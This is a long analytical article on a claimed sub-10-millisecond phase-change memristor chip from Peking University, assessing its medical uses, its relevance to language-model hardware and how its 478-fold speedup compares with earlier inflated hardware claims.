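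*Brain Shift in Neuronavigation of Brain Tumors* (Gerard, Kersten-Oertel and colleagues, 2021) reviews one group of operations in which rigid correction reduced the average error from 5.9 to 2.7 mm before the surgeon folded back the dura, but only from 7.5 to 6.7 mm after tumor removal. A better correction has to bend the MRI to fit the ultrasound, and computing time can matter for that step. The review also describes a related method, which bends ultrasound images from before and after tumor removal to fit each other. It was accurate to about 1.5 mm but took too long to be practical in surgery.

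This is the best medical case for the chip. A neural dynamical system produces the smooth deformation that the correction needs, and an ultrasound probe can supply new images many times a second, so the solver might well account for most of the delay. But the published result is for cortical surface reconstruction, so the team would need a network trained to follow a deforming brain in ultrasound images, which look very different from MRI. A GPU running a less demanding algorithm might also be fast enough.

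### Screening for Alzheimer's disease

Alzheimer's disease thins the cortex, and Diao reports that the team hopes fast, low-power brain modeling will help doctors find such changes early and follow them over time. The measurements are useful, but saving a few seconds on each won't lead to a noticeably earlier diagnosis.

*Diagnostic delay in early-onset Alzheimer's disease in Japan* (Kasuga, Shimizu and colleagues, 2026) found that patients whose symptoms began before age 65 waited an average of 138.3 weeks from first symptoms to diagnosis, compared with 99.6 weeks for older patients. More than half of the delay in each group came before the first medical visit. *Time to Diagnosis in Dementia* (Kusoro, Roche and colleagues, 2025) pooled ten studies and found an average of 3.5 years for all types of dementia.

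Screening healthy people would involve many more scans, but the scanning would still take much longer than the computing. Reconstructing a million brains at 21 seconds each would keep one A100 busy for about eight months, or ten of them for less than a month. Scanning a million people with the 16-minute protocol would take one MRI machine about 31 years of continuous use. *Guidelines and recommendations for radiologist staffing, education and training* (2025) also calls for 1.5 hours of a radiologist's time per hour of MRI room time, and warns that faster scanning increases the need for radiologists because each study still takes as long to read.

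Quick reconstruction could still help while the patient is in the scanner. Even slight head movement can bias measurements of cortical thickness, according to *Ultra-fast MRI for brain-age prediction in a real-world cognitive disorders clinic* (2026). If software rebuilt the surface immediately, staff could spot a bad scan and repeat it. Half a minute would be fast enough, and existing GPU methods already achieve that. The chip's low power use might matter more than its speed here, for example in a portable scanner without a large computer.

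### Brain–computer interfaces

A brain–computer interface turns brain signals into an action, such as moving a cursor or producing speech. This is a different problem from modeling the brain's shape. The signals change every few milliseconds, while the folds of a healthy adult's cortex look much the same from month to month. A surgeon might use a reconstruction of the cortical surface to decide where to put the electrodes, but one made before the operation is enough.

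*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (2026) describes a man with the nerve disease ALS who used an implant almost daily to communicate. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network converted his brain signals into probabilities for the sounds of English, and a language model then worked out the most likely words. The review *Full-Stack Architectures for Intelligent Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) mentions a faster system that synthesizes speech from brain signals with a latency below 10 milliseconds. Neither decoder, as described, involves rebuilding the cortex.

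Yang has a more ambitious use in mind. He argues in Diao's article that future interfaces will need to understand the state of the brain, predict how it will change and adjust their feedback accordingly. A neural dynamical system could in principle do this, because the same kind of equation can describe both moving vertices and changing brain activity. The chip's latency would then matter, because the interface would have to solve the equation repeatedly. Such a system would also need a model trained on brain signals and a test of its predictions, and the paper's abstract includes neither. The result on brain surfaces is evidence that the hardware can solve this type of equation quickly, but it provides little evidence about whether anyone can predict brain activity well enough for the idea to work.

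### The claim about the speed of the brain

Peking University's claim that the chip matches the speed of the human brain seems to rest on the 10-millisecond threshold in the paper's title. Zheng and Valov write that electrical impulses carry information through the cortex over tens of milliseconds, and that simulating a neural dynamical system in real time requires a latency below 10 milliseconds. So the threshold is a target for how quickly a computer should respond to keep up with a process in the brain.

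The chip meets that target for a single iteration, but reconstructing a full surface at the strict tolerance takes 426 milliseconds. A full reconstruction takes less than 10 milliseconds only at the loose tolerance, where it takes 3.8 milliseconds.

Meeting the target also doesn't make the chip comparable to a brain in speed. Two machines are equally fast only if they do the same work in the same time, and a brain doesn't calculate triangle meshes. Many ordinary circuits finish an operation in far less than 10 milliseconds. The chip's own clock ticks every 20 nanoseconds, but that doesn't mean it thinks hundreds of thousands of times faster than a person.

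The "neural" part of the method is an artificial network, and the changing quantities in this test were positions on a surface. The same system could describe a flowing liquid or a bending metal sheet. The method's name adds to the confusion. Neuroscience News wrote that the chip processes "continuous neural dynamics" at the brain's timescale, which sounds like a simulation of brain activity.

### What a clinical device would still need

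Neither Peking University nor Diao reports a trial of the chip in patients. Before a hospital could rely on it for diagnosis or surgery, a manufacturer would have to build a complete product and get approval from a medical regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration or China's National Medical Products Administration. The requirements would depend on the use, because a program that measures cortical thickness for a radiologist to check carries less risk than one that guides a surgeon's instruments.

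The evidence would have to include the patients the device is meant for, because a network that works on healthy young adults may fail on a brain with a tumor, severe shrinkage or an earlier operation. Software developers face the same problem, but their programs give nearly identical results from one GPU to another. The memory cells in two of these chips respond differently to the same pulse and drift as they age, so the manufacturer would also have to show that every unit stays accurate throughout its service life and can detect any loss of accuracy.

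Accurate surfaces on stored scans wouldn't be enough for surgery. Gerard and colleagues complain that brain-shift researchers test new mathematical methods on old data faster than they evaluate them in operations, which weakens the evidence. In a convincing trial, surgeons would use the device during operations, and researchers would compare its results with those of existing ultrasound and MRI guidance. They would record how often the display was wrong and whether surgeons removed more tumor without causing more harm.

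## Testing whether the speedup carries over to language models

Neither the abstract of *A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors* nor the statement from Peking University mentions a test on a language model, and most of the speedup would probably not carry over to one. The chip uses drift to set a solver's steps, but an ordinary language model has no solver and passes every piece of text through a fixed number of layers. Multiplication in memory could carry over, but other groups have been working on that for language models for years, and their results are better evidence of how well it would work than this chip's.

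### What language models need from hardware

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a standard model uses all of its parameters for each token. CortexODE's deformation network has 328,835 parameters. A small language model has about 8 billion, or 24,000 times as many, and Kimi K2.5, an open model from China, has a trillion.

At 4 bits each, 8 billion weights take up 4 gigabytes. That is too much to keep beside a GPU's arithmetic units, so the GPU fetches the weights from separate memory chips for every token. The A100 reads this memory at 2 terabytes per second, so each fetch takes 2 milliseconds. The multiplications take only about 0.05 milliseconds at the full speed of the A100's 16-bit matrix circuits, so a GPU serving one user spends most of its time waiting for weights.

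Companies that serve many users reduce this waiting by batching, in which the GPU fetches each weight once and applies it to every user's next token. With about 40 users, the arithmetic takes as long as the fetching.

Batching doesn't help with the other large store of data, the KV cache, because each conversation has its own. Language models use a mechanism called attention to compare each new token with earlier ones. To avoid repeating calculations, the model saves two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each token in each layer, so the cache grows with every token. *Analog in-memory computing attention mechanism for fast and energy-efficient large language models* (Leroux, Manea and colleagues, 2025) puts the cache for a single conversation with Mistral 7B at 8 gigabits, or one gigabyte.

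Suppose an A100 runs an 8-billion-weight model with caches of that size, and fetching data is the only thing that takes time:

| Conversations at once | Weights fetched per step | Cache fetched per step | Time per step | Speedup if the weights never move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 GB | 1 GB | 2.5 ms | 5 |
| 10 | 4 GB | 10 GB | 7 ms | 1.4 |
| 40 | 4 GB | 40 GB | 22 ms | 1.1 |

Keeping the weights in place therefore helps most when a device, such as a phone or a robot, serves one person. It helps much less in a data center handling many long conversations. Shorter conversations would increase the gain because their caches are smaller.

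The hardware also has to support models as they change. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), about the company's own chip, says each new model family still needs new kernels. A GPU or a programmable ASIC can run these kernels. The brain chip has a pipeline for one kind of equation, and its largest weight matrix is 128 × 128.

### Fixed weights and rewritten tokens

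A trained model's weights suit memory cells well. *Resistive Switching Random-Access Memory (RRAM)*, a review of a related memory technology, describes writing an ordinary neural network's weights to an array once and keeping them there for the model's lifetime. Running the network then only requires reading the cells.

Phase-change cells are poorly suited to holding the KV cache. Leroux and colleagues write that memories that keep their data without power are too slow to write, use too much energy and wear out too soon. How quickly the cells wear out depends on how the system uses them. If a model keeps the last 1,024 tokens and writes 100 tokens a second, it overwrites each cell about every 10 seconds. At that rate, a cell would last around four months if it survives a million writes, or centuries if it survives a billion. Reading long prompts wears the cells out faster, because the model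 then stores thousands of tokens a second. Slow writing is a problem in both cases, because setting a phase-change cell accurately takes repeated pulses and readings.

Attention can also require many analog-to-digital conversions. In *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026), Paul Manea explains that the number of attention scores grows with the length of the text, so digitizing them all can cancel the savings from analog computing. Mistral 7B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, and each head separately compares the new token with the earlier ones. With 8,000 earlier tokens, that makes about 8 million scores for every new token.

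For these reasons, most analog designs leave attention to digital circuits and use memory arrays only for the fixed weights.

### How much silicon 8 billion weights would take

Storing 8 billion weights at 4 bits each takes at least 8 billion cells with 16 levels. The brain chip uses a pair of cells for each signed weight, so its method would take 16 billion.

None of the public accounts gives the size of the chip's cells, but a few other figures set a plausible range:

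| Assumed cell | Area per cell | Area of 16 billion cells | Compared with the chip's 0.28 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical minimum for a flat grid of 40-nanometer lines | 0.0064 µm² | 102 mm² | 366 times |
| Compact two-transistor gain cell | 0.14 µm² | 2,240 mm² | 8,000 times |
| Leroux and colleagues' six-transistor gain cell | 1 µm² | 16,000 mm² | 57,000 times |
| The chip's own arrays, if they hold one 128 × 128 matrix | 8.5 µm² | 137,000 mm² | 488,000 times |

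The minimum allows one cell at each crossing of two wires, with a gap as wide as the wire, and leaves no room for the transistor that most designs put beside each cell. The two gain-cell sizes come from *Analog In-Memory Computing Attention Mechanism for Fast and Energy-Efficient Large Language Models* (Leroux, Manea and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of their paper. Gain cells store electric charge, so these sizes only indicate what a compact cell might need. The last row is probably too high, because the chip's arrays may hold several matrices and also include the cells that set the step length.

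The area in the second row is already 2.7 times that of an A100, and none of the rows includes converters or control circuits. A single-cell design would halve every figure.

Existing phase-change chips give a more practical comparison. Tom's Hardware's *IBM Touts Analog-Digital Hybrid Chip for AI Inferencing* describes a research chip with 64 compute tiles. Each tile holds a 256 × 256 matrix, so the chip stores about 4.2 million weights. A model with 8 billion weights would need about 1,900 of these chips, or about 470 of another IBM research chip that can store 17 million weights.

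Using one small array and reloading it for each part of the model would bring back the data movement that in-memory computing is meant to avoid, and it would quickly destroy phase-change cells. An array that holds one 128 × 128 matrix would need 488,000 reloads per token. Cells that survive a billion writes would wear out after about 2,000 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words of English.

### Analog hardware for language models

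Researchers have made progress on accuracy, mostly by simulating the hardware. Analog errors can make a model that works well on a GPU far less accurate. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026) reports simulations of this effect on Phi-4, a model with 14 billion weights. Phi-4 scored 74.4% on a set of benchmarks with ordinary arithmetic, but 27.0% on simulated arrays of resistive memory with 6-bit converters, one day after programming.

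The usual remedy is to train the model with simulated hardware errors until it tolerates them. Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (*Analog Foundation Models*, 2025) did this with Phi-3-mini and a 1-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2. Despite the noise, the models performed about as well as versions with 4-bit weights and 8-bit inputs. This is encouraging for cells with 16 levels, but the training used billions of tokens.

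Training only a small set of added weights takes less computation. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters (2024)* reports that this method raised the score of a simulated analog version of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 on a reasoning test from 37.98% to 70.74%, still about 15 points behind a digital model. Li, Wu and Chen also kept the original weights fixed on the arrays and trained small additions in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (2026), using Llama models of up to 8 billion weights. This could let a company adapt a model to a new task without rewriting billions of cells.

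#### Rotating the numbers before they reach the converter

Karfakis and Gupta avoided training altogether. They changed how the numbers appear on the array while leaving the intended calculation the same.

Suppose four columns should produce outputs of 8, 0, 0 and 0, and all four share one converter range. The range has to reach 8, which makes the converter's steps coarse. Now replace the outputs a, b, c and d with

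(a + b + c − d) / 2

(a + b − c + d) / 2

(a − b + c + d) / 2

(−a + b + c + d) / 2

These give 4, 4, 4 and −4. The largest size falls from 8 to 4, so the converter can use steps half as large. Applying the same four formulas again restores 8, 0, 0 and 0. The designer builds the first mixing into the weights before programming them, and digital circuits undo it after the conversion.

Karfakis and Gupta also mixed the inputs within each array and subtracted each input's average, then added the average's effect back digitally. Together these changes raised Phi-4's score from 27.0% to 72.2%, within 2.2 points of its score with ordinary arithmetic. Attention and the model's input and output layers still ran digitally.

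This is some of the strongest evidence that coarse, noisy memory cells can run a useful language model accurately, but it doesn't measure speed. For models that fit entirely in the arrays, Karfakis and Gupta cite system studies that project 40 to 140 times the energy efficiency of an A100.

#### Errors that carry forward

Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Autoregression* that everything a language model writes after a token depends on that token, so an error can spread. The brain-surface task doesn't have this weakness in the same form. If noise had a 1% chance of spoiling each token, a 100-token answer would have a 63% chance of containing at least one bad token.

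Feng and coauthors studied diffusion language models instead, which start with masked text and refine it over several passes. This work bears more directly on language models than the brain chip does. In simulations with noise measured on real silicon, more passes shrank the gap between the noisy model and a noise-free one. The extra passes take time, so a designer would have to give up some speed for accuracy, much as when setting a solver's tolerance. One of Feng's coauthors works at Peking University's School of Integrated Circuits, where Yang is also based.

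#### Mixture-of-experts models in stacked memory

Some large models contain many smaller networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. A company can add experts without adding much arithmetic, but it still has to store them all. *Efficient scaling of large language models with mixture of experts* (Büchel, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposed storing the experts in stacked layers of analog memory, where an unused expert takes up space but needs no data movement.

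They simulated an abstract version of this hardware and found that it suited such models better than ordinary ones. According to fmread's summary of the paper, the larger models ran with six times the throughput of an A100 and about a thousand times its energy efficiency. So even in a favorable simulation of hardware designed for language models, the speed advantage was far below 478 times.

Keeping every expert in place is also difficult in practice. The IBM talk *Tile efficiency is not system efficiency* covers this problem and the other operations that slow a system down once its memory arrays are fast. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees (2026)* partly addresses noise by running the most sensitive parts of the model on digital circuits.

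#### Attention in memory that forgets

Leroux and colleagues, at the Jülich research center, designed hardware for the KV cache, which phase-change memory handles badly. They store the cache in gain cells, each of which holds a number as charge on a capacitor. Writing to a cell takes a 10-nanosecond pulse. One array multiplies the query by the stored keys and sends the results as pulses to a second array, which multiplies them by the stored values. The design digitizes only the final result, which avoids digitizing millions of scores.

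They estimated 65 nanoseconds per token for the attention calculation and compared it with three Nvidia processors:

| Nvidia processor | Speedup for attention | Energy reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Jetson Nano, for small devices | 7,000 | 40,000 |
| RTX 4090, for consumers | 300 | 90,000 |
| H100, for data centers | 100 | 70,000 |

The same circuit is 7,000 or 100 times faster depending on the baseline. Even the 100-fold speedup over the H100 probably overstates the design's advantage, because the test used an attention mechanism the size of the one in GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and processed one token at a time. If the circuit takes 65 nanoseconds, a 100-fold speedup means the H100 takes 6.5 microseconds, which is about as long as a GPU needs just to start a kernel or two. A larger batch would use much more of the H100's capacity.

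The design exists only in circuit simulations, which modeled ordinary silicon transistors, but the compact layout assumes cells made with indium tin oxide. In the supplementary material, the ordinary silicon cell measures 3.9 by 4.9 micrometers, about 19 times the area of the cell in the compact layout.

Another concern is that the charge in the silicon cells leaks away with a time constant of 5 milliseconds. That is long enough in the simulation, where a token passes through all 12 attention layers in under a microsecond. If the rest of the model raised the time per token to one millisecond, the cells would have to hold their charge for about a second to cover a window of 1,024 tokens. The indium tin oxide cells hold their charge about a thousand times longer, which would solve the problem if manufacturers could build them reliably.

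The accuracy results are good for such coarse hardware, though the two models tested are tiny by 2026 standards. A simulated GPT-2 averaged 41.80% on six language tests, compared with 43.02% for the public model. A simulated version with 1.5 billion weights scored 51.69%, compared with 55.12% for the public version.

### Specialized chips that already run language models

Several companies have built digital chips for language models, and their measured gains over Nvidia hardware are much smaller than 478-fold. OpenAI published results for Jalapeño, its first chip, in August 2026. The comparison systems used Nvidia's GB200 for the first model below and the GB300 for the other two:

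| Model | Work per watt, each system at its best | Reduction in response time | Work per watt at the Nvidia system's fastest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 1.9 times | 1.7 times | 53.7 times |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.7 times | 3.6 times | 104.3 times |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.5 times | 3.4 times | 56.1 times |

The last column shows how a headline could have reported a 1.7-fold gain in efficiency as a 104-fold one. The Nvidia system's fastest speed with DeepSeek R1 was 169 tokens a second per user. At that speed, it processed only 118 tokens per second for each kilowatt, while Jalapeño processed 12,258. An operator who cared about efficiency would run the Nvidia system at a slower setting, where it processed 11,781 tokens per second for each kilowatt, compared with Jalapeño's best of 19,641. OpenAI led with the smaller ratio, though both are correct.

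These figures have some independent support. In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) say they watched the benchmark runs in OpenAI's laboratory, although OpenAI supplied the numbers. The tests used single requests of about 8,000 tokens with answers of about 1,000 tokens. Shan and colleagues warn that long sessions with AI agents put more strain on the cache and may produce different results.

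They also consider Nvidia's newer Rubin system a fairer comparison. Against the best published Rubin results, Jalapeño still produced more output per megawatt and about the same output per dollar. TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* notes that Nvidia's GB300 package, which draws more power, still leads by 20 to 25% on total throughput per chip.

Jalapeño gets much of its advantage from fetching data faster. Its memory supplies 15.4 terabytes per second, nearly twice as much as a B200's. The chip also keeps each part of the model and its cache close to the circuits that use them. GPUs already run language models fairly well, with software that engineers have tuned for years, so a specialized chip has less waste to remove than there may have been in the brain-surface baseline.

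Groq and Cerebras keep weights in fast digital memory on the processor itself. Groq's first chip has about 230 megabytes of this memory, so a 4-gigabyte model needs at least 18 chips. Cerebras's processor is the size of a dinner plate and has 44 gigabytes. Both designs avoid much of the time and energy spent fetching weights without introducing analog errors, but they use a lot of silicon.

### What it means for Nvidia

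The brain chip does not threaten Nvidia's business of selling processors to train and run AI models. It has not run such models, and its arrays are thousands of times too small to hold even a modest one.

Chips designed for language models matter more. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) describes Jalapeño as part of a trend of AI developers building their own chips to cut costs and depend less on Nvidia. Analysts disagree about how much this threatens Nvidia. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* argues that the chip doesn't compete directly with Nvidia's, because OpenAI keeps it for its own use and it can't train models. OpenAI also plans to keep deploying Nvidia processors widely.

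Shan and colleagues see a larger threat to Nvidia in OpenAI's use of its own AI models to write much of Jalapeño's software. CUDA, the software platform that most AI programmers use, has been Nvidia's strongest protection because moving to another chip meant rewriting a lot of code. With Jalapeño, OpenAI got three unfamiliar open models running well within two months. If other companies can do the same, CUDA will protect Nvidia less.

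AI-written software could eventually help analog chips too. Live in the Future names the lack of a compiler and a community of programmers as the strongest objection to the brain chip. AI-written software would weaken that objection, but it would not give the chip more memory cells.

### What it means for China's computing supply

China has trouble making equivalents of export-restricted Nvidia GPUs because it lacks access to the most advanced factories. A useful AI chip made with a 40-nanometer process would avoid that problem. Live in the Future lists SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, among the companies that run such processes in large volumes. Jalapeño, by contrast, uses one of TSMC's 3-nanometer processes and the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory.

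The amount of silicon needed to hold a language model's weights doesn't by itself rule the idea out. According to Live in the Future, a finished 40-nanometer wafer costs $3,000 to $4,000 and has an area of about 70,700 square millimeters. With 0.14-square-micrometer cells, one wafer could hold about 31 models with 8 billion weights each, at roughly $130 of silicon per model. Even at the low density estimated from the brain chip's arrays, one model would take about two wafers, or up to $8,000, which is still less than the $15,000 starting price the site gives for an A100.

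But those costs leave out the converters, the phase-change layers, faulty chips, packaging and the links between chips. The system would also need fast conventional memory for the KV cache, another advanced product that China would have to make or import. An A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory can hold the same 4-gigabyte model with plenty of room for users' conversations, and it can load a different model in seconds.

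Training is a further limit because it repeatedly changes the weights. GPUs handle this well, but it wears out phase-change cells. An analog chip that runs finished models could still help with training indirectly, by freeing the GPUs it replaced.

That benefit depends on a product that doesn't exist yet. A convincing prototype would hold a model with billions of weights, stay accurate for weeks and serve many users, with its speed and power use measured. Until Chinese laboratories have something like it, the brain chip won't reduce their need for restricted GPUs.

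## Comparing the claim with earlier ones and what became of them

Researchers have often announced speedups of a hundredfold or more over conventional processors. Two of these announcements closely resemble the 478-fold one: IBM's in 2017, which also relied on the physics of phase-change cells, and one from Peking University itself in 2025. In both cases the speedup was a projection, but some of the publicity presented it as a measured result.

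### IBM's 200-fold speedup

Sebastian, Tuma and colleagues (2017), in *Temporal correlation detection using computational phase-change memory*, used a million phase-change cells to find out which of a million on–off signals were related. Such a signal might record whether it rained at a weather station each hour. Each signal has its own cell, which gets a SET pulse whenever the signal is on. The pulse raises the cell's conductance a little, and it is stronger when more signals are on at that moment.

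Suppose signals A, B and C are on at one moment, A and B at the next, and D alone at a third. If the strength of each pulse equals the number of signals that are on, the cells for A and B each receive 3 + 2 = 5 units, the cell for C receives 3 and the cell for D receives 1. The cells for A and B, the two signals that tend to be on together, end up with the highest conductance.

In the main test, 95,525 of the signals were weakly related. The cells picked out most of them, scoring 0.93 on a measure where a perfect detector scores 1 and random labeling about 0.1. In a second test, on rainfall records from 270 US weather stations, the method agreed with a standard clustering program on 245.

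The team did run these experiments, but it didn't measure the 200-fold speedup. It got that figure by comparing the estimated time for a "hypothetical" memory module with the time a program took when the team ran it on four Nvidia P100 GPUs. The prototype pulsed its cells one after another, and each pulse lasted 50 nanoseconds. In the main test, whenever any cells needed a pulse, at least 12,500 did, so a round took at least 0.6 milliseconds. Hardware that pulsed all the cells at once would need only 50 nanoseconds.

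The GPU baseline was fairly strong. The P100 was a recent data-center model, and the team wrote the program to run across several GPUs and checked what limited its speed. The estimate for the module is harder to judge. The module would still have to count how many signals are on, which took about 2% of the GPU program's time. If it counted no faster than the GPUs, Amdahl's law would limit the speedup to 50-fold. A 200-fold speedup therefore requires the module's controller to count at least four times as fast as the GPUs did.

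Sebastian and colleagues also considered an ordinary digital chip designed for the same job. They concluded that the phase-change version would be much smaller but use about as much power while operating. So most of the hundredfold energy saving they projected over GPUs would probably have come from designing the chip for one job, not from the phase-change cells.

IBM's own announcement, *IBM scientists demonstrate in-memory computing with 1 million devices* (2017), said only that the technology "is expected to yield 200x improvements" in speed. A year later, an AIP Publishing press release, *A New Brain-Inspired Architecture Could Improve How Computers Handle Data* (2018), presented the speedup as a result, saying that "their prototype ran 200 times faster than conventional computers". It also quoted Sebastian as saying, "We could achieve 200 times faster performance", which could mean either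 that they had reached that speed or that they might.

No memory module of this kind appears to have reached the market since. Another group later used light for the same task in *An integrated photonics engine for unsupervised correlation detection*, and IBM's later phase-change chips multiply matrices for neural networks. In 2017, Sebastian and colleagues also suggested computing with the slow relaxation that causes conductance drift, as the 2026 brain chip now does.

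### Peking University's 1,000-fold speedup

In *Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving using resistive random-access memory chips*, Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a system they built to solve matrix equations, Ax = b, where A is a known table of numbers, b is a known list of numbers, and x is the list to find. Such equations come up in physical simulations and in wireless base stations that have to separate the signals of many phones. The system uses resistive memory cells, each with eight conductance levels.

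An analog circuit finds x quickly but roughly, so the system corrects the answer in rounds. In an example with single numbers, if the equation is 7x = 10 and the circuit is so coarse that it divides by 8 instead of 7, its first answer is 10 ÷ 8 = 1.25. A second, precise circuit calculates 7 × 1.25 = 8.75, which is 1.25 short of 10. Dividing this shortfall by 8 gives 0.156, which raises the answer to 1.406. Another round gives 1.426, close to the exact answer of 1.4286. Each round cuts the error to an eighth of its previous size, which adds three bits of precision.

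Zuo and colleagues measured about the same rate. Their system reached 24-bit precision on a 4 × 4 matrix in nine rounds, and it solved a 16 × 16 problem by splitting it into blocks. This was a real advance, because low precision has limited analog computing for decades.

The speed comparison went well beyond what they had built. They timed a rough solution at about 120 nanoseconds and a multiplication at about 60, then projected the speed of larger systems:

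| Assumption | Gain in throughput |
|---|---|
| 128 × 128 problems, split into blocks for 32 × 32 solving circuits (the largest one built was 8 × 8) | About 10 times a digital processor |
| One circuit that handles the whole 128 × 128 matrix | Roughly 10 times more |
| Faster amplifiers and other circuits | 4 times more |

Multiplying these gains gives about 400, or 1,000 to the nearest power of ten.

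The Nvidia baseline was a single core of an H100, which has 16,896 cores. The whole GPU is rated at 67 trillion single-precision operations per second, or about 4 billion per core. A thousand times that is 4 trillion, or 6% of the H100's rated speed.

Zuo and colleagues disclosed this choice in the paper and had a reason for it. A GPU's throughput grows with its number of cores, and one core has only a few million transistors, so they were comparing small pieces of circuitry. A designer could also put many analog solvers on one chip, and a whole H100 would run far below its rating on one small matrix. Still, hardly anyone who reads "1,000 times faster than an H100" will realize that the comparison is with one core. The energy comparison is easier to interpret because the number of cores doesn't affect it. The projected energy advantage was three to five times for 128 × 128 problems and nearly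 a hundred times in the best case.

The abstract cautiously uses "could offer", and the headline of Peking University's *China’s analogue AI chip could work 1,000 times faster than Nvidia GPU* (2025) also uses "could". The article makes the gain conditional on "future improvements", but it also repeats the team's claim that the device had already overtaken top GPUs on medium-sized equations, without mentioning the single core. Live Science's *China solves 'century-old problem' with new analog chip* dropped the "could" from its headline, where the chip "is 1,000 times faster", but kept "may be capable" in the line below. TMTPost (2025) reported that the chip "achieves" 100 to 1,000 times the throughput and energy efficiency of top GPUs.

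The university's resistive-memory chip was still a prototype the following summer, according to Silicon Chip's *Analog Computers, Part 2* (2026). In November 2026, *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* described splitting matrices into blocks as one possible way to handle large problems. It also described the precision of the analog-to-digital converters as a remaining concern that good design can manage.

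### What happened when researchers tuned both sides

In the years before 2010, researchers made similar claims for GPUs, reporting that they ran various programs 10 to 1,000 times faster than CPUs, the general-purpose processors at the center of ordinary computers. *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2010) compared an Nvidia GTX280 GPU with an Intel Core i7-960 CPU on 14 common computations, using well-tuned software on both. The GPU was only 2.5 times faster on average.

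| Computation | Earlier claim for GPUs | With both sides tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid simulation (lattice Boltzmann) | 114 times | 5 times |
| Pricing options by random sampling | 50 times | 1.8 times |
| Multiplying a sparse matrix by a vector | 50 times | 1.9 times |
| Fourier transform | 40 times | 3 times |
| Histogram | 40 times | 1.8 times |

The raw results show that the 2.5 figure is a geometric mean, the usual average for ratios. The ordinary average is about 3.6, because one computation had a much larger speedup than the rest. The CPU was faster on two of the 14 computations.

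Lee and colleagues attribute the larger claims to comparing a powerful GPU with a laptop CPU, and carefully tuned GPU code with untuned CPU code. But they all worked at Intel, which made the CPU. The blogger mrb objected in *Debunking Intel's Attempt to Debunk the GPU Performance Myth* that they had compared a recent Intel processor with a two-year-old GPU. The objection is fair, and a newer GPU would have widened the gap. However, Lee and colleagues also left out the time it takes to move data to the GPU, which worked in the GPU's favor.

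The tests of GPU solver libraries described earlier showed that software can still make a difference as large as the gap between these claims and the tuned results.

#### Neural networks that solve equations

The largest study of inflated speedups is about software. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed 82 papers that compared the speed of neural networks with that of standard numerical methods for solving the equations of fluid flow. Of these, 76 claimed that the neural network was faster.

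They judged each of the 76 papers by two rules. The two methods must be compared at equal accuracy or equal running time, because a standard solver also gets faster when it is allowed to be less accurate. The standard method must also be an efficient one for that equation. By their count, 60 of the papers (79%) broke at least one rule. The papers that followed both tended to report smaller gains.

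McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with better standard methods. In nine cases the new standard method was at least a hundred times faster than the old one, and in seven it beat the neural network. The developers of the Fourier neural operator, a popular method, had reported a speedup of up to 1,000 times, but this fell to 7 times in the new comparison. In another case, a reported 1,000-fold speedup became a tenfold slowdown.

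These ten were not a random sample. The pair concentrated on frequently cited papers about fairly simple problems, so the result doesn't show that 70% of all such claims would fail. The ratings also involve judgment. McGreivy and Hakim wrote to every paper's authors and received 15 replies, six of which disagreed with them, and they changed six ratings as a result. They also excluded ordinary differential equations, the kind the brain chip solves. Their findings are a reason to check the A100 baseline, but they don't show how likely it is to be weak.

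Failures also tend to go unpublished. In a sample of 232 abstracts from the same field, 220 mentioned only positive results and none mentioned only negative ones. If chip research is similar, readers mostly hear about the tasks a new design did well on.

McGreivy and Hakim also recommend counting the cost of preparing a fast method. If preparation takes time C, the old method takes time t per job, and the speedup is s, the new method pays off after

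N = C / (t × (1 − 1/s)) jobs

If a laboratory spent 40 hours (144,000 seconds) getting a brain chip to work, it would recover that time after roughly 7,000 brains at the strict tolerance, where the A100 takes 21 seconds per brain and the chip is about 50 times faster. At the loose tolerance, the laboratory would need about 80,000 brains even with a 478-fold speedup, because the A100 takes only 1.8 seconds per brain.

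### Large speedups that lasted

Defenders of such claims can reply that a specialized circuit should be far faster at the task it was designed for, and that comparing it with a general-purpose processor shows customers what they would gain by switching. There is good evidence for the first point. One of the 14 computations that Lee and colleagues tuned tested whether two objects in a game or simulation collide. The GPU stayed 14.9 times faster at it because the program could use Nvidia's circuits for looking up surface textures.

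Bitcoin mining is a much bigger example. Miners feed numbers into a fixed function until one gives a small enough result, and trial and error is the only known method. They relied on GPUs until dedicated chips arrived in 2013 and soon replaced them. A modern mining machine makes about 200 trillion attempts per second, compared with roughly 10 billion for a fast GPU. The machine draws about eight times as much power, but it is still more than a thousand times faster for the same power.

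This gain held up because mining consists almost entirely of computing one function, which Bitcoin's rules fix. Very little data has to move, anyone can check a result immediately, and a miner whose machine is slower than advertised loses money. The brain chip also repeats one kind of calculation, but it handles only one stage of a longer job and gives approximate answers. Its users could also switch to a different algorithm for making brain surfaces.

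### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Earlier case | Does it apply to the 478 figure? |
|---|---|---|
| News reports present a projection as a measurement | IBM's 200-fold and Peking University's 1,000-fold speedups | Partly: the team built and measured a chip, but also used simulations, which most reports left out |
| The rival runs untuned software | Early claims for GPUs over CPUs | Unknown |
| The timing covers only part of the job | GPU times without data transfer, in Lee and colleagues' tests | Partly: 478 is for a complete surface, but not for the steps before and after it |
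| The headline uses the top of the range | The best case for Peking University's matrix solver | Yes |
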